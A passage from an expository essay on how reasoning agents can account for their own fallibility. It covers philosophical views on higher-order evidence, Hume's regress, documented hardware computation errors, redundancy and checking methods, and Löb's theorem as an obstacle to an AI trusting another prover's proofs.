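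If Aisha treats herself as an instrument with e = 0.5, the formula returns the p she started with. Her calculation then gives her no evidence, and she should go back to what she thought about the fuel before she did it. Many philosophers agree that she should at least become much less confident. This is puzzling because hypoxia has no bearing on how much fuel is in the tank. Somebody on the ground who looked at the same charts and readings would have no reason to change his mind on learning how high Aisha was flying.

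In Christensen's main example, a logician proves a theorem of logic, checks the proof several times and is very confident. A trusted colleague then tells him that someone has been putting a drug into people's coffee. The drug makes 99% of people prone to reasoning errors, and most of them notice nothing except sweaty palms. The logician has just had coffee, and his palms are sweaty. He could reason that he has proved the theorem, so it is true, so a mistake can't have led him to a false belief. Christensen thinks it would be irrational for him to stay certain on these grounds, even if he is in the immune 1% and his proof is flawless. He could dismiss any doubt this way, however well supported, so the argument can't be a good reply to mild doubts either.

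Even an agent that never makes logical mistakes would have this problem, according to Christensen, because it could not be certain that it never makes them. A perfect record up to noon does not rule out an error at one minute past. He concludes that three ideals conflict for any agent with limited information:

- Its beliefs should obey the laws of probability, so it should be certain of every theorem it considers.
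- Its beliefs about its own reliability should fit the evidence.
- Its confidence in a conclusion should reflect how reliable it believes the reasoning behind it to be.

An agent that satisfies the first two ideals and has any evidence that it is fallible will violate the third. Christensen calls this an epistemic version of Murphy's law, since the mere possibility of a mistake guarantees that the agent falls short of some ideal. He still considers coherence an ideal. Similarly, scientists want theories to be simple and to fit the data, even though they sometimes have to give up some of one to get more of the other.

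Christensen doubts that there is an easy formal rule for making this trade. A natural proposal, modelled on Garber's, is to treat the theorem as an unknown and use the update formula to calculate how likely it is to be true, given that a reasoner with a certain error rate seems to have proved it. Christensen objects that this makes the quality of the reasoning irrelevant. He imagines an excellent reasoner and a poor one who have the same evidence about their own abilities and reach the same conclusion, the first flawlessly and the second through blunders. The formula gives both the same probability, but the excellent reasoner's belief seems more rational.

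This objection has little force for someone reading an answer off a screen, because she did none of the reasoning. It matters more for an agent that is itself the machine and has the steps in memory. That agent can inspect the steps, but only with the same hardware, so the inspection is best seen as another run, whose errors may not be independent of the first run's. If the excellent reasoner can notice that her steps are good, she has better evidence about her error rate than the poor reasoner does, and the formula will reflect that. Otherwise, it is hard to see how she could use the difference between them in deciding what to bet on.

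### The case for sticking to a correct calculation

On the opposing view, Aisha should go on believing that she has enough fuel after she notices her altitude. If her gauges and maps logically entail that she has enough, they still entail it after she notices, because adding information never cancels an entailment. This view assumes that rationality requires people to believe what their evidence entails.

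Titelbaum reaches a similar conclusion from the widely accepted principle that it is irrational to hold a belief while believing that rationality forbids it. Suppose someone's situation requires a belief but also permits her to think that rationality forbids it. If she gives up the belief, she fails to do what her situation requires. If she keeps it, she violates the principle. So no situation can permit this mistake. Titelbaum extends the argument to all mistakes about what rationality requires, provided they concern matters one could settle by reasoning alone.

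He applies this to Greg, who does some arithmetic correctly and then meets a thousand mathematical experts who all say his figures imply the opposite answer. If Greg deferred to them, he would believe that his figures had required the opposite answer all along. That would be a mistake about what rationality requires, so Greg must stick to his answer.

Titelbaum admits that this feels preposterous. He allows that the experts may weaken Greg's justification, though never so much that the evidence favors the other side, or that Greg may have no rationally flawless option. Critics object that Greg cannot know that he is the one who got the sum right. Titelbaum replies that the rule is conditional. It applies to people who calculated correctly and isn't meant to help anyone determine whether they did.

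The philosopher Declan Smithies defends certainty about logic in a different way in *Ideal Rationality and Logical Omniscience*. He argues that logical truths themselves justify belief in them, and that experience can't defeat this justification, though it can stop someone from using it. On this view, the news about the coffee leaves the logician's justification for his theorem intact but may prevent him from forming a justified belief based on it. Smithies also separates ordinary rationality, which allows for human limits, from ideal rationality, which demands certainty about every logical truth regardless of those limits.

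Mattias Skipper replies in *Higher-Order Evidence and the Normativity of Logic* that even an infallible agent would be dogmatic to ignore evidence that its logical beliefs were irrational. He adds that Smithies' view would lead agents to believe, without any reason, that they had been lucky. The logician who stays certain must think he is probably one of the few people the drug doesn't affect. His only evidence for this is his own proof, which the drug may have caused him to get wrong.

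Much of this dispute comes from asking different questions. Titelbaum assesses a person's beliefs against her situation, and he says that such an assessment need not be advice. An agent deciding how much to stake on a result needs a rule it can apply with the information it has. Suppose a hundred logicians have drunk the drugged coffee, and each tries to follow the rule "keep your belief if your proof is correct". Each thinks their own proof is correct, so all hundred keep their beliefs, including those whose proofs are bad. A rule that tells them to discount their proofs by the drug's known error rate leaves the immune logician less confident than she deserves to be, but all of them can follow it. The discounting rule is therefore more useful for an agent that may be running on faulty hardware, whatever one decides about ideal rationality.

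### Measuring the error rate on the suspect machine

To apply the formula, an agent needs a value for e, and it can't get one by asking itself whether its answers were correct. Christensen imagines an agent that becomes certain of 10,000 theorems and concludes that, since all of them are true, it must be extraordinarily good at proving theorems. He compares this to a driver who reads the fuel gauge to learn how much fuel is in the tank, reads it again to learn what the gauge shows, and takes the match as proof that the gauge is accurate.

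The same trick is a problem for a compromise view, which says Aisha should keep her belief about the fuel while also believing that her evidence probably doesn't support it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that critics of this view point out that if she did this on many flights, she could count each conclusion as a success. She would then have an excellent track record and conclude that the altitude had never affected her.

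A real test must be one the agent could fail. Christensen counts it as evidence if other people have checked the proofs, if the theorems appear in a logic book, or if several attempts at the same proof gave the same result. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz gives a similar example of someone who does logical proofs in her head and finds that they all lead to conclusions she already knew on other grounds. She can reasonably infer that she is good at such proofs. Repeated attempts are the weakest of these tests for a machine, because a machine with a permanent fault would pass by getting the same wrong result every time.

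### Hume's regress

An agent with good test results still has to remember them, count them and divide, all on the machine it is testing. Its estimate of e could therefore be wrong, and so could its estimate of how likely that is.

David Hume thought that this line of reasoning, if people followed it consistently, would destroy all belief. In the section of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739) on scepticism with regard to reason, he wrote that the rules of arithmetic are certain but the people who apply them make mistakes. A careful person should therefore lower her confidence in a calculation to allow for the chance that she made one. But her estimate of that chance is also fallible and needs its own correction, and so on without end. Hume held that each correction weakens the original belief, and that an infinite series of reductions would leave nothing of any finite quantity. He expected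 people to keep believing things anyway, because nature compels them to, as it compels them to breathe.

The mathematical step is wrong as it stands. Let e₁ be the chance of an error in the calculation, e₂ the chance of an error in the judgement about that calculation, and so on up the series. If each correction multiplies the agent's confidence by the chance that there was no error at that level, then after n corrections it is

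(1 − e₁)(1 − e₂)…(1 − eₙ).

If every e is 1%, the product shrinks toward zero, falling to about 37% after 100 corrections and less than 0.01% after 1,000. But if each e is below 1 and the infinite series of them has a finite sum, the product levels off above zero. For example, if the values of e are 1%, 0.5%, 0.25% and so on, halving each time, they add up to 2%, and confidence never falls below 98%.

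The agent's confidence can fall towards zero even if its doubts shrink towards zero. If the doubts are 1%, then half of 1%, then a third of 1% and so on, their sum grows without limit and the agent's confidence tends to zero, but so slowly that it would take about 10³⁰ corrections to halve it.

Multiplying also gives only the chance that every judgement was right. The number could still be prime if one of them was wrong, so a proper calculation adds the chance of that. Suppose the user thought "prime" and "composite" equally likely before the run, and that each new level of reflection gives a 1% chance that everything below it is worthless, in which case she should return to 50%. Endless reflection then takes her from 99% back towards 50%, rather than towards zero. Her probability for "prime" could hardly approach zero, since she would then be nearly certain of "composite", and Hume's argument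 would apply to that belief as well.

Often a further doubt should not change her confidence. Suppose she had put her machine's error rate at 1% and now realises that it is equally likely to be 0.5% or 1.5%. The average is still 1%, and only the average matters for a single run, so she should still be 99% sure. Reflection may also show that she had been too pessimistic, in which case her confidence should go up, whereas Hume assumed that corrections always lower it.

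Uncertainty about the error rate matters more when she repeats the run, because both runs share the same true rate. In the example, two agreeing runs leave a doubt of about 0.013% instead of 0.010%. If she instead thinks there is a 99% chance the machine never errs and a 1% chance it always does, the average error rate is again 1%, but a second run does not reduce her doubt.

Doubts about an estimated error rate also matter more when the estimate is very low, because the true rate can be much higher than the estimate but can't be much lower. Suppose an agent calculates that its error rate is one in a trillion, but allows a one-in-a-million chance that the true rate is 1%. Its expected error rate is then about one in a hundred million, ten thousand times higher than the estimate. For a very reliable machine, most of the remaining doubt may come from the possibility that the estimate is wrong.

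The reply to Hume shows that endless self-correction need not destroy belief, but it assumes that the doubts shrink fast enough or average out, which no theorem guarantees. It also assumes that the agent multiplies and averages correctly, and that errors at different levels do not all have the same cause. If a defective multiplier spoils the primality test, the calculation of the error rate and the check of that calculation, the agent may get a series of small, quickly shrinking doubts that are all wrong.

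A similar regress arises for the rules of reasoning themselves. According to the Stanford entry, Maria Lasonen-Aarnio argues that if doubts about one's reasoning can override any rule, they can also override the rule that says when to give in to such doubts. Either this goes on forever or it stops at some rule that no doubt can override. She concludes that such doubts never override a rule, but others accept a stopping point. Adam Elga, for example, does not apply the principle of deferring to higher-order evidence to itself. Skipper argues in *Does Rationality Demand Higher-Order Certainty?* that people should always be certain about what they should believe, and that this doesn't make them insensitive to evidence about their own reasoning.

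An agent could treat Bayes' theorem as beyond doubt, and so know which calculation to do, while staying unsure whether its hardware has done it correctly. To find a defect that affects all its arithmetic, the agent needs evidence that doesn't depend on that arithmetic, such as a result from a machine of a different design.

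## How often hardware gets mathematics wrong, and what checking achieves

In 1994 Thomas Nicely, a mathematician at Lynchburg College in Virginia, compared his new computer's results with those of an older machine of a different design and found that the new one sometimes divided wrongly.

Nicely (1995), in *Enumeration to 1e14 of the twin primes and Brun's constant*, describes the calculation. Twin primes are primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. Nobody knows whether there are infinitely many pairs, but Viggo Brun proved in 1919 that the sum of their reciprocals,

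(1/3 + 1/5) + (1/5 + 1/7) + (1/11 + 1/13) + …,

approaches a finite limit. Nicely wanted a more precise value for that limit, so he had a group of personal computers find all the twin primes up to 10¹⁴ and add up their reciprocals.

He did not trust the machines, so he built several checks into the program. It also counted ordinary primes so he could compare the count with published values. It calculated each reciprocal twice, with the processor's floating-point arithmetic to 19 digits and with a software package that used very long integers, at first to 26 decimal places and later to 53.

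On 13 June 1994, three months after adding a Pentium to his group of computers, Nicely found that the count of primes below 2 × 10¹³ was wrong. He searched his program for mistakes and found compiler bugs, which he took to be the cause. In September he restarted the calculation and ran every part on two machines. The Pentium and his wife's 486, an older Intel model, gave different sums of twin-prime reciprocals for the first trillion numbers. He repeatedly halved the range until he traced the difference to one pair of twin primes, 824,633,702,441 and 824,633,702,443, whose reciprocals the Pentium had calculated incorrectly.

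Comparing the two methods of calculating reciprocals should have caught this on the Pentium alone. *Pentium FDIV flaw* (Nicely, 2011) says that their sums did differ, but by less than Nicely expected from ordinary rounding. The long-integer package still used floating-point arithmetic for a few steps, so its results were wrong too. The two algorithms looked independent but shared a divider, so the flaw was a common-cause fault.

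It took him another two and a half weeks to be sure the Pentium was at fault. A colleague's Pentium with a different motherboard made the same error, which ruled out the motherboard. The error also appeared in a spreadsheet and in a program written in another language, which ruled out the compiler. A 486 with the same type of data bus as the Pentium divided correctly, which ruled out the bus. Finally he tried a Pentium on display in an office supply shop, and it made the error as well.

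The processor looked up parts of each quotient in a table, and five of the table's cells were blank by mistake. Intel estimated that about one in 8.77 billion random divisions would go wrong, but a long calculation can involve billions of divisions. There are about 1.87 billion pairs of twin primes below a trillion, so summing their reciprocals takes about 3.7 billion divisions. If these behaved like random divisions, the chance of at least one error would be about one in three.

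After Intel replaced the chip, Nicely kept running everything in duplicate and found more errors. Twice he traced them to memory chips that failed intermittently, and the memory's error detection had reported neither problem. A disk failure also produced a lot of wrong but plausible data. He recommended doing any important computation twice if there is no simple way to check it, preferably with different processors, operating systems, software and algorithms. He admitted that this much independence is hard to achieve.

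Thomas Nicely estimated that a wrong result on a flawed Pentium was between a thousand and a million times more likely to come from a software error than from the processor. The seL4 developers, who suspect the hardware before the logic, are in a different position because they have proved their code correct. As software improves, hardware faults account for a larger share of the remaining doubt.

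### Processors that fail on particular numbers

Nearly every early Pentium had the division flaw. In the cases that data-centre operators have described since, a single chip, and often a single core within it, computes wrongly while others of the same model work. (A core is a part of a processor that can run a program by itself.)

The main example in *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* began with missing files. A Facebook application calculated the size of each compressed file before unpacking it, and skipped the file if the size was 0. One machine sometimes calculated a size of 0 for files that were not empty, so the application never unpacked them. The machine's logs showed nothing unusual. The error came and went while the program used many cores, but when engineers confined it to core 59, the core always returned 0 instead of 156 for the integer part of 1.1⁵³. It correctly returned 142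 for the integer part of 1.1⁵².

Other wrong answers from the same processor were harder to spot. It calculated 1.1¹⁰⁷ as 32,809 instead of 26,854, which is about the right size and so looks plausible at a glance. To find the faulty instruction, the engineers had to cut a program from 430,000 lines of machine instructions to 60 that still reproduced the error.

An agent that estimates its error rate from past tests could miss a defect like the one in core 59, which would have passed any number of tests that used 1.1⁵². Facebook looks for such defects by giving machines calculations with known answers when they are out of service for maintenance, on a regular schedule, or in short bursts alongside normal work. These tests can find a defect only if they include the numbers that trigger it.

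*Cores that don't count* (Govindaraju, 2021) describes similar defects at Google and calls the affected cores "mercurial". Small changes in a program could greatly change how often such a core made errors. One core made a repeatable mistake in AES, a standard encryption method. When the same core decrypted the data, it made a second mistake that exactly undid the first, restoring the original text, but decryption on any other machine produced gibberish.

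The obvious way to test encryption is to decrypt the result and check that it matches the original. On this core, that test always passed despite the fault, but decrypting on a second machine would have revealed the problem immediately.

### What the measured rates measure

Google's engineers found a few mercurial cores per several thousand machines. Facebook found hundreds of defective processors among hundreds of thousands of machines, and Vavelidou and colleagues report a similar estimate of one chip in a thousand. These figures count chips, so they give an agent a starting probability that it is running on a defective one, before it has looked at any evidence about its own. They can't be used directly as the error rate e of a computation, because a defective chip may do most calculations correctly, and a stray particle may still cause an error in a sound one.

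Training a large AI model runs one computation on thousands of chips for weeks, which gives operators many chances to notice faults. Meta's report on its Llama 3 models (2024) lists 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on about 16,000 graphics processors, and attributes six of them to silent data corruption, a count that includes only the cases someone noticed. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025), by Ma, Pei and colleagues, compares the same training steps on healthy machines and on machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn because of silent errors. Most errors changed the intermediate results only slightly, but over longer runs they could lead to a model with different weights, and sometimes they caused a sudden jump in the training error.

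A model can still work after a slightly wrong step because later steps partly compensate for it, but in a primality test one wrong bit usually changes everything that follows.

In 2026 Gabriele Svelto, an engineer at Mozilla, reported figures for home computers. Mozilla had received about 470,000 Firefox crash reports in one week, and about 25,000 of them, or one in twenty, showed signs of a flipped bit. He considers the detection method conservative and thinks the true number is at least twice as high, which would mean that faulty hardware causes up to 10% of crashes. Excluding crashes caused by a lack of memory or other resources, he estimates about 15%.

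Mozilla checked the method by running a memory test on users' machines after a crash. For every two crashes that looked like bit flips, the test found one hardware problem, although it ran for at most three seconds and checked at most one gigabyte of memory. This is good evidence that the method detects real hardware faults. The doubling from 5% to 10% is Svelto's own judgement.

He had started looking into the problem because colleagues were trying to explain seemingly impossible crashes in the garbage collector. This part of the browser scans large areas of memory for data the browser no longer needs, so it is especially likely to come across a bad bit.

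The figures are shares of crashes, so a user can't infer from them how likely her own computer is to make an error. Machines with bad memory crash more often and so send more reports, and Mozilla deliberately doesn't record which reports come from the same machine. The reports also leave out every flipped bit that didn't cause a crash, including those that produce silent errors. Svelto says many of the affected machines have just one bad bit in all their memory. Such a machine may work normally for a long time before something important is stored in that bit.

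### A quarter of a century of double-checking

The most useful hardware error rates for primality testing come from the Great Internet Mersenne Prime Search (GIMPS), a volunteer project that looks for primes of the form 2ᵖ − 1. For almost 25 years, it ran each test on one computer and later repeated it on another to guard against hardware errors.

The project used the Lucas–Lehmer test. Starting with 4, the computer squares the number, subtracts 2, and keeps the remainder after division by 2ᵖ − 1. It repeats these steps until it has done them p − 2 times. For an odd prime p, the final remainder is 0 exactly when 2ᵖ − 1 is prime. If it isn't 0, the computer reports part of the remainder for comparison with the second run. Two independent errors would almost never give the same remainder.

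According to the encyclopedia article *Great Internet Mersenne Prime Search*, the double-checks showed that 1.5% of tests were wrong when the computer had reported no serious error, and half were wrong when it had reported at least one.

Machines that seem to work well can still fail 1.5% of tests because each test is so long. With p around 50 million, the computer squares numbers with 15 million digits about 50 million times. If 1.5% of such tests fail, the machines make one error in about 3.3 billion squarings. This is an illustration, since the historical rate covers tests of many sizes. Volunteers' machines also vary, and some owners run theirs faster than the manufacturer recommends.

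Like Fermat's test, the Lucas–Lehmer test reports a prime only if the calculation ends in one exact value, so a random fault is much more likely to cause the test to miss a prime than to make a composite number look prime. GIMPS still has several years' worth of double-checks to do, and says that an undiscovered prime may be among the numbers left to check.

Even a crude warning is useful. The program multiplies its huge numbers with floating-point arithmetic, which should give values very close to whole numbers, and then rounds them. If a value is more than 0.4 away from the nearest whole number, the program reports an error, because it may round to the wrong one. A test with no warning has a 98.5% chance of being right, compared with about 50% for a test with a serious warning.

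### Three machines and a vote

The simplest way to correct errors, and not merely notice them, is to run a computation on three machines and accept the answer that at least two of them give. Suppose the question has a yes-or-no answer and each machine errs independently with probability e. The majority is wrong if exactly two machines err, which has probability 3e²(1 − e), or if all three do, which has probability e³. Adding these gives

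3e² − 2e³.

When e = 1%, the vote is wrong about 0.03% of the time, or roughly once in 3,400 computations. When e = 50%, voting makes no difference, and above 50% it makes errors more likely.

The formula assumes that the device that counts the votes never fails. If this voter gives the wrong answer once in a thousand times, the whole system is wrong about 0.13% of the time. Most of those errors come from the voter, so better machines would hardly help. A common-cause fault, which spoils all three machines in the same way, has the same effect. If the chance of such a fault is 0.1%, the system's error rate is again about 0.13%, even if the voter never fails.

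Four of the Space Shuttle's computers ran identical software and compared results. A fifth carried backup software that a separate team had written, in case the main software contained a mistake that all four would share. Because the fifth computer was the same model as the others, this arrangement protected the crew much better against a common software fault than against a mistake in the processor's design.

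### Reliable computers from unreliable parts

The voter can also be made of several unreliable parts, but then something has to combine their outputs, and that may fail too. The mathematician John von Neumann took up this regress in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1956), where he asked whether a machine could be much more reliable than any of its parts.

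He considered a simple part that takes three inputs and outputs whatever the majority of them say. Let η be the probability that each input is wrong, and let ε be the probability that the part malfunctions and outputs the opposite of what it should. The majority of the inputs is wrong with probability 3η² − 2η³. The output is wrong if the inputs misled the part or the part malfunctioned, but not if both happened, since then the errors cancel. So the probability of a wrong output is

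η′ = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

Suppose ε is 1% and the inputs are wrong 10% of the time. The output is then wrong about 3.7% of the time. If three independent outputs like this go into another such part, its output is wrong about 1.4% of the time, and further layers bring the rate down to 1.03%, where it stays. The layers remove nearly all the original input errors, and almost all the errors that remain come from malfunctions in the last part.

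If ε is 20%, the same procedure increases the error rate instead. Inputs that are wrong 10% of the time give outputs that are wrong about 22% of the time after one layer, 27% after two, and about 50% after many, when the signal is lost. With this arrangement, repeated voting can preserve a signal indefinitely if ε is below 1/6, but not if it is above.

A result carried on a single wire can never be more reliable than the part that drives the wire. Von Neumann therefore replaced every wire with a large bundle of wires carrying the same signal, and read a bundle as "1" if nearly all its wires were on and as "0" if nearly all were off. A few malfunctioning parts then change a few wires but not the reading. This method requires much more hardware. For parts that fail once in 200 operations, he calculated that bundles of 1,000 wires would still give a wrong reading a few percent of the time, while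 bundles of 10,000 would almost never do so.

Von Neumann's result shows that a machine made of fallible parts need not become less trustworthy with every step it takes. But it assumes that the hardware's parts fail independently, or nearly so, that their failure rate is below the threshold, and that they are wired together correctly.

### Checking an answer without repeating the work

Many answers are easier to check than to find. To check a division, one can multiply the quotient by the divisor. Nicely gives a test that anyone could run on a Pentium, which is to calculate

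4,195,835 − 3,145,727 × (4,195,835 / 3,145,727).

The correct result is 0, but a flawed Pentium displayed 256. The test reveals the error even on the defective machine because multiplication does not use the faulty table. On Google's mercurial core, by contrast, the check went through the same defective circuits as the calculation.

Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan turned this idea into a general theory in *Designing Programs That Check Their Work* (1989). They define a program checker as a short program that examines another program's output on a particular input, and may also run that program on other inputs. The checker must almost always accept the output if the program is correct on every input, and almost always reject it if the output is wrong. If the program is correct on this input but wrong on others, the checker may accept or reject the output.

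They also required the checker to run faster than any program that solves the problem. This saves time and also ensures that the checker works differently from the program it checks. A checker with enough time to solve the problem again might do so in the same way and repeat the program's mistakes.

One of their examples concerns graphs, which are networks of points and lines. Two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one can produce the other. Suppose a program reports that graphs G and H are not isomorphic. The checker secretly picks one of them at random, scrambles its labels, and runs the program to test whether the scrambled graph is isomorphic to G. If G and H are not isomorphic, a correct program will answer "yes" exactly when the checker picked G. If they are isomorphic, the scrambled graph contains no trace of which one the checker picked, so the program's answer will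 fail to match the pick half the time. A false report has less than a one-in-a-million chance of passing 20 rounds.

Such a checker examines the answer the machine actually gave, so it also catches hardware faults, which a proof that the program is correct does not. It relies on its own few steps being carried out correctly and on its coin tosses staying random and hidden from the program. The tosses might not stay hidden if the checker and the program share a chip and a fault can leak data between them.

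Some answers come with a certificate, extra information that lets anybody verify the answer quickly. For example, a number's factors certify that it is composite. In 1903 Frank Nelson Cole showed that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is composite by multiplying 193,707,721 by 761,838,257,287. Finding these factors had taken him years, but anyone could check them with one multiplication. Vaughan Pratt proved in 1975 that every prime also has a short certificate, which uses the prime factors of the number one less than the prime.

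With a certificate, such as the factors of a large number, people can check an answer without trusting the machine that found it. If the factors multiply to the right number, they are correct even if that machine was defective or badly programmed. The check still relies on the premise that the hardware doing the multiplication works, but this is a much smaller claim, and people can test it by repeating the multiplication on as many different machines as they like, or on paper.

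### How the Gerbicz check protects a primality test

For a long time, GIMPS had nothing like this for most of its results. When the Lucas–Lehmer test shows that a number is composite, it doesn't produce factors, so the only evidence is that a computer's long calculation did not end in 0. One partial check, run every 12 hours, had a 50% chance of catching an error, according to *Great Internet Mersenne Prime Search*. Beyond that, the project could check a result only by repeating the whole test.

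According to Prime-Wiki's *Gerbicz error checking*, Robert Gerbicz proposed a much better check in August 2017 on an online forum for people who search for such primes. It works with a different test, a version of Fermat's test, which GIMPS began using in 2018. To test N = 2ᵖ − 1, the computer starts with 3 and squares it p times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by N. If N is prime, the result is 9. A few composite numbers might also give 9, so the project confirms any apparent prime with the Lucas–Lehmer test.

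The table shows the test for the prime N = 127 = 2⁷ − 1. In the lower row, a fault flips one bit after the third squaring and changes 84 to 85. The machine makes no further mistakes.

| Squarings done | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct run | 3 | 9 | 81 | 84 | 71 | 88 | 124 | 9 |
| Run with one flipped bit | 3 | 9 | 81 | 85 | 113 | 69 | 62 | 34 |

The faulty run ends in 34, so it would report that 127 is composite. The last four columns look normal because each value in them is the correct square of the one before it.

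Gerbicz's check uses values saved at regular intervals. Call the starting value u₀ and the value after i squarings uᵢ, and save every L-th value. Squaring a saved value L times should give the next saved value. This must also hold for products, because the square of a product is the product of the squares. As *On the Gerbicz error check* sets out, after k blocks of L squarings a correct run must satisfy

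u_L × u_2L × … × u_kL = (u₀ × u_L × … × u_(k−1)L)^(2^L),

where both sides are remainders after division by N. One equation therefore tests all k blocks together.

With L = 2 and k = 3, the saved values in the correct run are 3, 81, 71 and 124. On the left, 81 × 71 × 124 leaves a remainder of 19. On the right, 3 × 81 × 71 leaves 108, and squaring this twice gives 19 as well. In the faulty run the saved values are 3, 81, 113 and 62. The left side is then 50 and the right side is 73, so the program knows that something has gone wrong. It can go back to the last point at which the equation held and continue from there. (The seventh squaring lies outside these three blocks and would need a check of its own.)

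In a real test, L might be 1,000. The program then multiplies one more value into the product after every 1,000 squarings and checks the equation after every million. Over a million squarings, this takes about 1,000 multiplications and 1,000 extra squarings, which adds 0.2% to the work, compared with 100% for a complete second run.

GIMPS estimates that results with this check are more than 99.999% reliable, but it still considers double-checking necessary because the program may contain a mistake and a volunteer may forge a result. Some errors can still pass the check. Its equation holds for any number N, so if a fault corrupts N before the test starts, the machine will correctly test the wrong number and pass. If a fault turns a saved value into 0 early on, both sides of the equation become 0, and the program has to look for this separately. The faulty machine also does the final comparison.

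A dishonest volunteer could make up values that satisfy the equation. *On the Gerbicz error check* suggests that the person checking the result raise each saved value to a small random power before multiplying. A volunteer who doesn't know these powers in advance can't prepare false values that fit them.

Since 2020, GIMPS's software has used a related method to produce a certificate with each result. A second computer still checks the result, but it does so by verifying the certificate, a different calculation that takes a small fraction of the original work. GIMPS says this has saved tens of thousands of double-checks, and it no longer assigns new numbers for first-time Lucas–Lehmer tests.

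### Proof checkers and the memory they run in

A formal proof is a certificate for a theorem. It spells out every step in a formal language, so that a program can check each one against the rules of logic. In 2005 Georges Gonthier announced a formal proof of the four-colour theorem that included the theorem's large calculation. A mathematician who accepts this proof no longer has to trust a program written specially for the theorem, only the general proof checker.

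Designers of proof assistants try to minimize the amount of code that must be trusted. In an approach that Robin Milner and his colleagues developed in Edinburgh in the 1970s, only a small kernel can produce theorems. The kernel contains one function for each rule of logic. These functions return values of type "theorem", and the programming language prevents any other code from creating values of that type. Mistakes in the rest of the system, which may be very large, may stop it from finding a proof, but they can't make it accept a false statement as a theorem. The kernel of HOL Light, a well-known example, is only a few hundred lines long.

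The kernel, the compiler and the software that runs the compiled program must still be trusted, unless they are proved correct too. Two projects have done this. Jared Davis's theorem prover, Milawa, runs on a version of the Lisp programming language that Magnus Myreen verified. Myreen and Davis then proved, in a separate system, that the machine code running Milawa accepts only true statements. Candle (2022), by Oskar Abrahamsson, Myreen and colleagues, is a version of HOL Light with the same kind of proof.

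The proofs extend only to the machine code and, like seL4's, assume that the processor behaves as a mathematical model predicts. Core 59 would have matched that model when computing 1.1⁵² but not 1.1⁵³.

*Using Memory Errors to Attack a Virtual Machine* (2003), by Sudhakar Govindavajhala and Andrew Appel, shows that a single flipped bit can let a program bypass the protections of its programming language. Java, like the languages in which people write proof kernels, relies on types to keep parts of a program from interfering with one another. Govindavajhala and Appel wrote a Java program that obeyed all the rules, filled the memory with addresses of objects of one type, and waited for a fault. If a fault flipped a bit in one of these addresses, the address was likely to point to an object of a different type. The program could then treat the same piece of memory as both a number and an address,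 which let it read or change anything in memory. A single flipped bit in the program's data gave it this control about 70% of the time. To produce errors without waiting for a cosmic ray, they heated the memory chips with a lamp.

The same weakness affects a kernel that uses types to protect its theorems, because the computer stores theorems in memory as bits, like any other data. If a system has proved "127 is prime" and a fault flips the last bit of the stored number, the system now holds "126 is prime" as a theorem, even though the kernel worked correctly.

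This does not mean that such accidents are common, because Govindavajhala and Appel designed their program so that almost any flipped bit would help it. In an ordinary proof checker, most flipped bits would do nothing, cause a crash or make the checker reject a correct proof. An honest user therefore faces much less risk than someone who runs an attacker's program. Memory that corrects single flipped bits also prevents most such attacks.

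A system that can write out its proofs in full has better protection, because someone else can check the same proof with a separately written checker on a processor of a different design. A false theorem then gets through only if both checkers accept a wrong step, which is very unlikely unless they share a fault or start from the same corrupted statement. A person can read the statement on both screens to check that it is the one she wanted. An agent that is itself one of the machines has to read and compare the two reports with its own circuits, so it still needs the hardware premise for that short comparison.

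## Trusting proofs found by another machine or an earlier self

Suppose an AI does all its mathematical reasoning in Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, and comes across an automated theorem prover. After careful checks, it concludes that the prover works correctly and uses the same axioms. The prover then signals that it has just completed a formal proof of a lemma that would be very useful to the AI. But *Naturalistic trust among AIs* (Fallenstein, 2013) explains that an agent that reasons only in Peano arithmetic can't accept the lemma on this basis, although it would have accepted it at once if it had found the same proof itself.

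### Löb's theorem

Let L be the lemma and □L the statement "Peano arithmetic proves L". Gödel showed how to represent proofs as numbers, so □L is itself a statement of arithmetic. The AI would like to reason as follows.

1. The prover displays L.
2. The prover displays only statements that it has proved in Peano arithmetic.
3. So Peano arithmetic proves L (□L).
4. If Peano arithmetic proves L, then L is true (□L → L).
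5. So L is true.

The AI has good evidence for the first two steps, and the third follows from them. Most mathematicians believe the fourth, whatever L is. But in 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved that if Peano arithmetic proves □L → L, it also proves L. The AI can therefore prove the fourth step only for lemmas that it could have proved without looking at the display.

Löb's proof uses a self-referential sentence K, constructed to be equivalent to □K → L, where □K means that K is provable in Peano arithmetic. Suppose Peano arithmetic proves □L → L. Then the following argument can be carried out within Peano arithmetic. If K is provable, so is □K → L, because the two are equivalent. □K is also provable, because a machine could check the proof of K line by line, and arithmetic can represent that check. Together these give a proof of L. So □K implies □L, and since □L implies L, □K implies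 L. This last implication is equivalent to K, so Peano arithmetic proves K. It therefore also proves □K, and L follows.

These steps turn any proof of step 4 into a proof of L, so the AI gains nothing by looking for a proof of step 4 instead. If L is a false statement such as 0 = 1, step 4 amounts to the claim that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that Gödel's theorem is therefore a special case of Löb's theorem.

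The problem recurs with stronger axioms. If the AI's designers add step 4 as an axiom for every L, the AI can trust a prover that uses plain Peano arithmetic, but not one that uses the new, larger set of axioms. *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* describes the general result that a purely logical agent can trust only agents whose reasoning system is strictly weaker than its own. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff had drawn attention to this in a 2013 paper on self-modifying AIs.

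Limited memory and time don't remove the problem either. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proved a version of Löb's theorem for systems that can write and check proofs only up to a certain length. His proof assumed that the system can verify a proof internally in a number of steps proportional to the proof's length. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) replaces this assumption with a theorem that allows the number of steps to grow as any fixed power of the length.

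The difficulty also affects formal models of knowledge and belief. Standard logics of knowledge contain the axiom that whatever an agent knows is true, which has the same form as step 4. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that these logics, and the usual logics of belief, become inconsistent once they can express self-referential sentences.

### Proofs in the agent's own memory

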